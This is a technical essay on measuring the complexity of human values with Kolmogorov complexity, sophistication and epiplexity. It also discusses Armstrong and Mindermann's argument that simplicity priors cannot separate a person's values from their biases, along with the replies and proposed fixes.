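Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, show more generally that a distribution $P$ is almost always a good model for a string $x$ drawn at random from it. With probability at least $1 - 2^{-c}$, the complexity of $x$ given $P$ is no more than $c$ bits below $-\log_2 P(x)$. Suppose that human values came from simple laws and a great many chance events. The 20,332-bit program that simulates the universe and extracts a utility function would then define a distribution over possible values,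 provided that it always halts. On a version of sophistication that requires only this kind of fit, human values would almost certainly score no more than about 20,000 bits, even if their K were in the millions.

The best argument for a high K therefore doesn't support high sophistication. Strings with high sophistication exist, but according to Vereshchagin and Shen, whether any occur in the real world is a philosophical question.

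An AI that had only the model would still be dangerous, because it would know that people have a thousand desires but not how strong each one is. It would not know, for example, whether people would give up friendship for a slightly better dinner. An AI that has to act on these desires needs to know their strengths, even if a theorist can treat them as noise.

Sophistication is better suited to judging how well an agent learns. The usual standard compares the agent with one that knows its true environment from the start. This comparison is unfair when the environment is a simple template with a long arbitrary string built in, such as a building whose doors all have random codes, because no agent can learn the codes quickly. One proposal in alignment research therefore groups an agent's hypotheses by their "sophisticated core", the first part of the best two-part code, and compares the agent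 with one that knows the template but not the door codes. As stated, the proposal doesn't require the core to be a program that always finishes, so it needs Vitányi's restriction to avoid putting every hypothesis into one group.

### Structure for an observer with limited time

Sophistication sets no limit on running time, so a simulation of the whole universe qualifies as part of a model. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply a two-part code to observers with limited computing power. Their object is a source of data $X$ instead of a single string. Among the programs that assign probabilities to the possible data within $T$ steps, they take the program $P^*$ that minimises

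$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program. The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity of the source. The second term for $P^*$ is the source's time-bounded entropy, which measures the part of the data that looks random to this observer.

Encryption shows how this measure differs from K. A program can stretch a 256-bit secret key into a million bits that look random. The K of the result is at most the length of the program plus the key. But if the method is secure, no observer without the key can find the pattern in a feasible time, so nearly all of the million bits count as noise rather than structure.

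Finzi and colleagues also trained language models on three cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates from its random starting state. They quickly learned rule 15, which produced little structure or noise. They made no progress on rule 30, which produced noise without structure. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power, and the measured epiplexity was high. Given the starting rows, the K of the final rows is very small under all three rules.

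Epiplexity seems closer than K to what people mean when they call values complex. The rules of chess are short, but AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, ended up with megabytes of information in its network. If human values are deep rather than complex, a limited observer may likewise have a lot to learn about them, despite their low K.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. At each step, they count how many more bits it takes to encode the next piece of data with the current network than with the finished one, and add up the differences. If the number of bits per piece falls steadily from 8 to 5 over a million pieces, the estimate is about 1.5 million bits of structure. This method is a heuristic, and a more rigorous one takes two to ten times as long and typically gives figures several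 times lower, although the two mostly rank data sets similarly. A figure for the epiplexity of human moral judgements would therefore depend on the method as well as on the judgements.

It would also depend on what the observer already had. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the structure in a simulator's output can collapse for an observer who has the simulator's code. Similarly, a set of moral judgements might contain little new structure for a network already trained on human writing. That would be evidence about $K(V|h)$ with a time limit, not about $K(V)$.

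### Machine dependence and computability

The coding theorem implies that Soares's measure, $K_\Sigma$, is uncomputable. Since $K_\Sigma(x)$ is never above $K(x)$, a program that computed $K_\Sigma$ would give lower bounds on K that rise without limit, which the Berry argument rules out. As for sophistication, *Algorithmic Statistics*, by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, reports that a method for finding the simplest adequate model of every string could also be used to compute K and decide which programs halt. Finzi and colleagues add that, by Chaitin's theorem, a formal system cannot prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant.

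Epiplexity can be computable because it limits how long programs may run. If the distribution of the data is known exactly, a computer could in principle try every program up to the necessary length, though this would take far too long in practice. MDL is computable when a statistician restricts it to a manageable class of models and chooses a code for them.

| Measure | Bits it counts as structure for the rule with 50 exceptions | Bits it counts as noise | Depends on the machine | Computable |
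|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 492, with no separate noise | None | Yes | No |
| Soares's measure | 492, less at most a constant | None | Yes | No |
| MDL | 210 | 282 | Through the code for models | Yes, for a restricted class |
| Sophistication | 210 | 282 | Yes | No |
| Epiplexity | About 210, if the rule runs within the limit | About 282 | Yes, and on the time limit | In principle, for a known source |

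The machine $L_V$ prints human values, $V$, when its program is the single bit 0, so Soares's measure gives $V$ at most one bit on that machine. The sophistication of $V$ is also tiny on $L_V$, because the set containing only $V$ is an adequate model with a very short description. A statistician can get a similar result with MDL by choosing a code that gives $V$ the shortest codeword. Epiplexity is small on $L_V$ too, because a short, fast program can assign probability 1 to $V$.

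## Inferring values from behaviour with a simplicity prior

An AI that learns values by watching people has to distinguish what they want from the habits they regret. Separating pattern from noise is not enough, because a habit is a pattern too. Inverse reinforcement learning is the general task of finding the reward function behind an agent's behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent makes the best choices, apart from random errors. But people also make systematic errors, so one might instead assume nothing about their rationality and use a simplicity prior to find the most plausible combination of values and errors.

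*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, NeurIPS 2018) argues that a simplicity prior is not enough to infer values from behaviour. The paper proves part of the argument and leaves the rest as a conjecture.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Let $R$ be a reward function and $p$ a planner, so that $p(R)$ is a policy. The pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the AI already knows $\pi$ completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so its only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

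For any reward $R$ and any policy $\pi$, some planner turns $R$ into $\pi$. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$.

Suppose the café customer has two states, early and late, and two actions, ordering coffee and ordering tea. She orders coffee in both states. She wants coffee early and tea late, but she repeats her early order out of habit. The table shows this intended pair and four others that produce the same behaviour.

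| Pair | Reward for coffee and tea, early | Reward for coffee and tea, late | What the planner does | What an AI maximising the reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended pair, $(p,R)$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Picks the best drink early and repeats it late | Coffee early, tea late |
| Indifferent planner, $(p_\pi,0)$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Orders coffee whatever the reward | Anything |
| Greedy planner, $(p_g,R_\pi)$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Picks the highest immediate reward | Coffee both times |
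| Anti-greedy planner, $(-p_g,-R_\pi)$ | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Tea both times |
| Intended pair negated, $(-p,-R)$ | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Picks the worst drink early and repeats it late | Tea early, coffee late |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. If rewards can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 reward functions for this café. For each of them, a quarter of all possible planners output the customer's policy. So if every planner is equally likely, observing her behaviour doesn't change the probability of any of the 81 reward functions.

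This ignorance can lead to large losses. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever policy the AI follows, it loses at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function. Suppose one drink is worth 1 and the other −1, and the AI doesn't know which is which. Serving the wrong one loses 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average, and no other method can guarantee a smaller average loss. A reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* saw little new in this part of the paper and thought the argument about simplicity was the main contribution.

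### Why the degenerate pairs are simple

Results of this kind usually disappear when simpler hypotheses get more weight. Here they don't, because the degenerate pairs are simple as well.

The complexity of a pair, $K_L(p,R)$, is the length of the shortest program in language $L$ that outputs both parts. Some language gives the intended pair a one-bit program, so any theorem about simplicity has to restrict $L$. Armstrong and Mindermann do this with four conversions, each of which starts from an arbitrary pair $(p,R)$:

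1. Run $p$ on $R$ to get the policy, then return the indifferent planner for that policy with a reward of zero.
2. Run $p$ on $R$, then return the greedy planner with a reward of 1 for following the policy.
3. Do the same as in the second conversion, but negate both parts.
4. Return $(-p,-R)$, where $-p$ flips the sign of the reward it receives and passes it to $p$.

A language is **c-reasonable** if none of these conversions ever raises the complexity of a pair by more than $c$ bits. In Python, each one takes a single line. If `p`, `R` and a list of actions `A` are already defined, these are the second and fourth, with `P` and `S` as the new planner and reward:

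```
q=p(R);P=lambda r:lambda s:max(A,key=lambda a:r(s,a));S=lambda s,a:a==q(s)
P=lambda r:p(lambda s,a:-r(s,a));S=lambda s,a:-R(s,a)
```

The longest of the four lines has 77 characters, or 616 bits, so $c$ is around 700 bits with some overhead. For an ordinary language, $c$ seems small compared with the complexity of a human policy, though the reviewer worried that the constant in the submitted draft could be large.

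To prove that the degenerate pairs are nearly the simplest, let $(p,R)$ be the simplest pair compatible with $\pi$. The first conversion turns it into $(p_\pi,0)$ and adds at most $c$ bits. No compatible pair is simpler than $(p,R)$, so

$$K_L(p,R) \le K_L(p_\pi,0) \le K_L(p,R)+c.$$

The second and third conversions give the same bounds for the other two degenerate pairs.

The result about negation holds for every pair, not just the simplest. The fourth conversion gives $K_L(-p,-R)\le K_L(p,R)+c$. Negating a second time restores the original pair, so the inequality also holds in the other direction, and

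$$|K_L(p,R)-K_L(-p,-R)|\le c.$$

A person's true values and their exact opposite, each with a suitable planner, therefore have nearly the same complexity.

Two pairs with nearly the same complexity can still have very different probabilities. With a prior proportional to $2^{-K}$, a pair that is 700 bits more complex than another is $2^{700}$ times less probable. The theorems show that the intended pair is at most $c$ bits simpler than the degenerate ones, but they don't show that it is more complex.

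### Other ways to measure simplicity

The greedy planner has to run the policy once for each action to find out which action earns the reward. With four actions, this raises the pair's Kt complexity by only about 2 bits, because Kt adds just the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. In the appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann also consider KT, which adds the running time itself. For a policy that takes a million steps to run, the three extra runs would then add about three million.

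The indifferent planner avoids this problem because it runs the policy once and does not use the reward. For the greedy and anti-greedy planners, Armstrong and Mindermann need the extra assumption that a planner receives the source code of the reward function. The planner can then detect code that only checks whether an action follows the policy, and run the policy directly.

Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner does not help either, because a reward of zero is about as simple as a reward can be and the greedy planner is among the simplest planners. Requiring the planner and reward to have similar complexity would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a hybrid that uses the indifferent planner in half the states and the greedy one in the rest.

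Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gave an earlier version of the theorem. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, added a note that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thought the result suggested, but did not prove, that other ways of favouring simple models in machine learning would also fail.

### The unproved conjecture

The theorems do not establish whether the intended pair, meaning the one compatible with human judgements about rationality, is among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not, and give three arguments that they describe as mostly qualitative.

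One argument is that the intended pair contains a lot of information about biases. Given the pair, a program can calculate how much worse each of the person's choices is than the best available one. In the café, this loss is 0 early and 1 late. For a real person, the program can calculate a loss for every situation. For the indifferent and greedy pairs, the loss is always 0.

They also argue that judgements about rationality are partly accidental. A 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments. A particular split of the policy into planner and reward would therefore contain information about whoever made the judgements, as well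 as the information in the policy itself.

People have looked for a simple method of inferring values from behaviour and have not found one. Economists' theory of revealed preference comes closest to an explicit method, but it assumes that people choose what they want, and someone who fails to achieve a goal may not have wanted to fail.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepted the theorems but thought these arguments gave little support to the conjecture. He considered the hypothesis that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs all contain the policy, so the best way to build them would then be to start with the intended pair and add a few bits. A search for the shortest program would therefore find the intended pair first. Kokotajlo didn't believe this hypothesis, but he argued that the paper had not ruled it out.

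On his view, the complexity of human biases doesn't matter, because the policy is complex too. A messy brain in a varied world produces the policy, so even the shortest description of it may be very long. It also doesn't matter that the intended pair contains information that the policy lacks. Every program for the policy contains details that the policy doesn't determine, yet the shortest such program is by definition no more complex than the policy.

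Armstrong replied with an analogy about compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second large one. The file with two pictures has to be larger if the pictures are at least partly independent. The first picture stands for the policy and the second for the list of biases. Kokotajlo answered that the policy and the biases lack this independence under his hypothesis, so Armstrong was assuming what he needed to prove.

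A standard result about Kolmogorov complexity, the chain rule, shows what they disagree about. Let $\pi^*$ be the shortest program for the policy. Since a pair determines its policy,

$$K(p,R)=K(\pi)+K(p,R\,|\,\pi^*),$$

give or take a constant. If 1,000 yes-or-no judgements about what counts as a mistake can't be compressed even with the help of $\pi^*$, the intended pair is about 1,000 bits more complex than the policy. If a short rule extracts them all from $\pi^*$, the difference is small, however intricate the biases are. So Kokotajlo is right that the argument from the complexity of biases does not establish the conjecture.

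The argument from accidental judgements is more relevant, but it also has a gap. A policy covers everything a person would do, including what she would say if asked whether the late coffee was a mistake. So a short rule might be to ask her under specified conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann object that her answers would depend on her history and on how the questioner frames the issue. But choosing one of a million ways of asking adds only 20 bits. The real difficulty is that a simplicity prior gives no reason to prefer one way of asking to another of the same length.

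Shah similarly argued in the discussion that if $N$ ways of splitting the policy have similar complexity, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is about $1/N$. Kokotajlo replied that similar complexity is not the same complexity. Adding a pointless twist to a good theory produces another of similar length, but a search for the shortest theory will still find the original. This answers the objection for rivals that are modified copies of the intended pair, but not for independent rivals that are equally short.

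The shortest program for a person's behaviour may also contain no planner or reward. It might simulate her neurons, or simulate a universe and find her in it. Shah said he would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. Kokotajlo himself expected a mature theory of the brain to have many components, and expected people to disagree about which ones an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on. If the shortest program isn't divided into a planner and a reward, the simplest planner-reward pair is probably a degenerate one built around that program.

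### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo also objected that the argument would undermine physics too. Let $C$ be the initial conditions of the universe, $L$ its laws and $E$ everything that happens, so that $L(C)=E$. One degenerate pair has empty initial conditions and a law that lists $E$. Another has $E$ as the initial conditions and a law that returns them unchanged. Both are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair, yet many people trust simplicity to lead physicists to the true laws.

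Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to predicting the policy, and simplicity is good enough for that. An AI that serves people also needs to know which part of the policy to satisfy. Kokotajlo replied that scientists also need to separate laws from conditions, because they ask what would have happened if things had been different. For example, according to the law that lists $E$, posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have made no difference to whether a launch happened.

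Another commenter identified a better disanalogy. The laws of physics turn each state of the universe into the next, so its history contains countless examples of them at work. But a person has only one reward function, so her planner produces only one policy. Watching her for longer reveals more of that policy, but never what her planner would do with a different reward function.

### Does the negation result survive?

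The negation theorem does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the intended pair is the simplest, its negation is at most $c$ bits longer. Kokotajlo objected that every theory has a counterpart that differs from it by two cancelling changes, and that nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless.

That reply works if the changes require extra code, but negation can require almost none. In Python, `max` and `min` have the same length, so a planner that picks the lowest score needs no more bits than one that picks the highest. Adding a minus sign to the reward takes 8 bits, which makes the negated pair 256 times less probable. If the original program was written in terms of losses, the negated one may even be shorter.

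In physics, two theories that always make the same predictions can usually be treated as one. With values, the difference matters because an AI following the twin would do the opposite of what the person wants. If both get equal weight, every action has an expected reward of zero and the AI has no reason to prefer one to another. The reply therefore doesn't refute the theorem, which identifies a weakness of simplicity priors, but one more piece of information would be enough to fix that weakness. Armstrong said in the same discussion that two bits would exclude all the standard degenerate pairs, but he was concerned that other pairs, almost as bad, would still fit the added information.

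### Assuming a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observations alone can't justify. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences, so they must share some such assumptions.

A strong version specifies the planner in advance. Many researchers assume that people choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that better actions are more likely but not certain. If the café customer orders coffee on 73% of her late visits and tea on the rest, coffee's value must exceed tea's by

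$$\ln(0.73/0.27)\approx 1.$$

With this planner, behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, where the reward for events that never happen is also undetermined. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) removes the remaining freedom with a convention that selects one reward from each group of equivalent rewards.

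The remaining freedom in the reward can still matter in a new environment, so it helps to watch the agent in several. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee a reward that works elsewhere, even if that reward isn't fully determined. The choice of environments also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which optimal behaviour in one environment leaves strictly more rewards possible than optimal behaviour in another. In games, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that a single fixed pair of policies may not determine the exact reward, and aims instead for one that preserves the players' strategic behaviour.

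These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the results assume that agents are optimal or nearly optimal. If the customer's late coffee is a habit, the exponential rule gives a precise but wrong answer, and more data only makes the AI more confident in it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that methods based only on behaviour need strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions. It also describes work from 2019 in which researchers learned the planner from examples with known rewards and policies.

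### Labelled examples

A weaker assumption is that people can correctly label some choices as mistakes. In the comments on Armstrong's post, a reader said he had picked up a knife in his kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this one observation ruled out several of the degenerate rewards. Armstrong replied that ruling out any particular reward is easy, but ruling out enough of them amounts to writing the intended reward by hand. The reader answered that each test rules out a large share of the bad rewards at once.

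The number of labels needed depends on the size of the gap in the conjecture. Suppose the intended pair is 1,000 bits longer than the simplest degenerate pair, and people label choices as wanted or mistaken, with about half in each group. A degenerate pair doesn't help predict these labels, so a description that uses it has to store them separately, at about one bit each. After somewhat more than 1,000 labels, the intended pair gives the shorter total description. If the gap is a billion bits, people could not feasibly collect enough labels by hand.

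Armstrong (2020) later hoped, in *Learning human preferences*, that a few labels could teach an AI roughly what a preference is, so that it could then learn much more from psychology papers, fiction and Wikipedia. Without the labels, these texts are just more human behaviour to predict, like the speeches of a dishonest politician.

In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. Anchoring, the bias in which an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, formally resembles a taste. Moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. An AI might learn categories that match every label but misclassify unlabelled cases. More intelligence would not help if the examples left the categories undefined.

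A commenter on Armstrong's later post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the customer orders coffee late but approves of a friend's advice to order tea, the difference is evidence of a bias. This still assumes that approval is sometimes a better guide to preferences than action.

### Looking inside the agent

Two agents with the same behaviour may run different algorithms. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of three kings and two tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She can call (match his bet) or fold. She may want to win money, or she may want Bob to win so that he feels flattered and likes her.

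Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She could be using an algorithm that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. She could also be using one that estimates her chance from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Both algorithms produce the same action in this hand, but the first suggests that she wants money, and the second that she is attracted to Bob and wants to lose to him.

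Reading the algorithm this way works only if variable names such as "probability of winning" mean what they appear to mean. A human brain has no such labels, so researchers would first have to find out what its internal signals represent.

Even complete knowledge of an agent's algorithm may not be enough to determine its values. Armstrong's earlier post describes an agent that presses one button until someone operates a switch, then presses another until someone operates the switch again. The same algorithm is compatible with three interpretations. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch coerces it. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an obligation. Or the switch may change what the agent wants.

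### Comparing a goal's length with its success

Some researchers try to identify goals by checking whether a short goal explains a lot of behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two kinds of explanation. A device is a direct rule for turning inputs into outputs. An agent is a utility function together with a planner that usually takes the best action. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, takes a huge list of numbers to describe as a device, but its goal, to win the game, can be stated briefly.

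Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. They gave the two kinds of explanation equal prior probability and considered four possible goals for the agent. The figures below are negative natural logarithms of the probability each explanation assigned to the path, so lower is better.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
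| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1. The method also classifies the detour as the work of an agent, so it tolerates some mistakes. It avoids the degenerate pairs because Orseau and colleagues fix the planner and allow only four goals.

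Comparing agent and device descriptions is harder when all programs and goals are allowed. Under a prior based on program length alone, a device description can include the goal and the planner, so an agent description can never be much shorter. If the prior also penalizes devices for running time but doesn't penalize agents for planning time, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the length of the utility function twice. A utility function that rewards following a particular policy is about as long as the policy itself, so counting it twice heavily penalizes this kind of explanation.

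Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, applies Bayes' theorem to any structure in a simulated world. The probability that utility function $u$ is the structure's goal is proportional to

$$P(\text{structure}\,|\,u)\times P(u).$$

The first factor is the chance that an approximately rational designer who wanted to maximise $u$ would choose this structure. The second favours simpler goals. Suppose there are $2^{1000}$ possible structures. A goal that only this structure satisfies might take 1,000 bits to state, so its score is about $2^{-1000}$. A 100-bit goal that $2^{300}$ structures serve equally well scores $2^{-100}\times 2^{-300}=2^{-400}$, which is far higher. If almost any structure would serve a goal, such as increasing entropy, the fact that this one serves it is little evidence for that goal.

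Assuming that an agent is approximately rational can lead to the wrong goal being inferred when the agent makes a serious mistake. The post *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp caught in a trap baited with sugar water. Under reasonably general ways of weighing accuracy against complexity, the hypothesis that the wasp wanted to end up in the trap scores better than the hypothesis that it wanted sugar. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) leaves out description length. It scores a utility function by how well the assumption that an agent is optimising it predicts the agent's decisions. This score measures how strongly the behaviour points towards a goal, not whether the agent wants it.

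Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposed a definition that compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of achieving it. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there is a utility function $U$ and a set of beliefs such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well satisfies

$$K(\pi')\ge K(U)+B+g.$$

$B$ measures, in bits, how far the beliefs depart from a general simplicity prior. A reward for following a policy is about as complex as the policy, so its $g$ is about zero. Contrived beliefs fail in the same way because they make $B$ large.

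However, a short program can search for the best policy for an ordinary goal in a simple environment, so $K(\pi')$ is low. Kosoy therefore also proposed a version that penalizes computing time and memory. Under this version, a strong chess player can have a high $g$ even though perfect play has a low $K$.

Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals in this sense, though she later thought her formal statement was probably false. A commenter objected that two different utility functions could have the same best policy. She replied that an AI doesn't have to identify the right one. If a person does as well as possible with limited computing power, the AI only needs to find a policy that uses more computing power to do better by the same standard.
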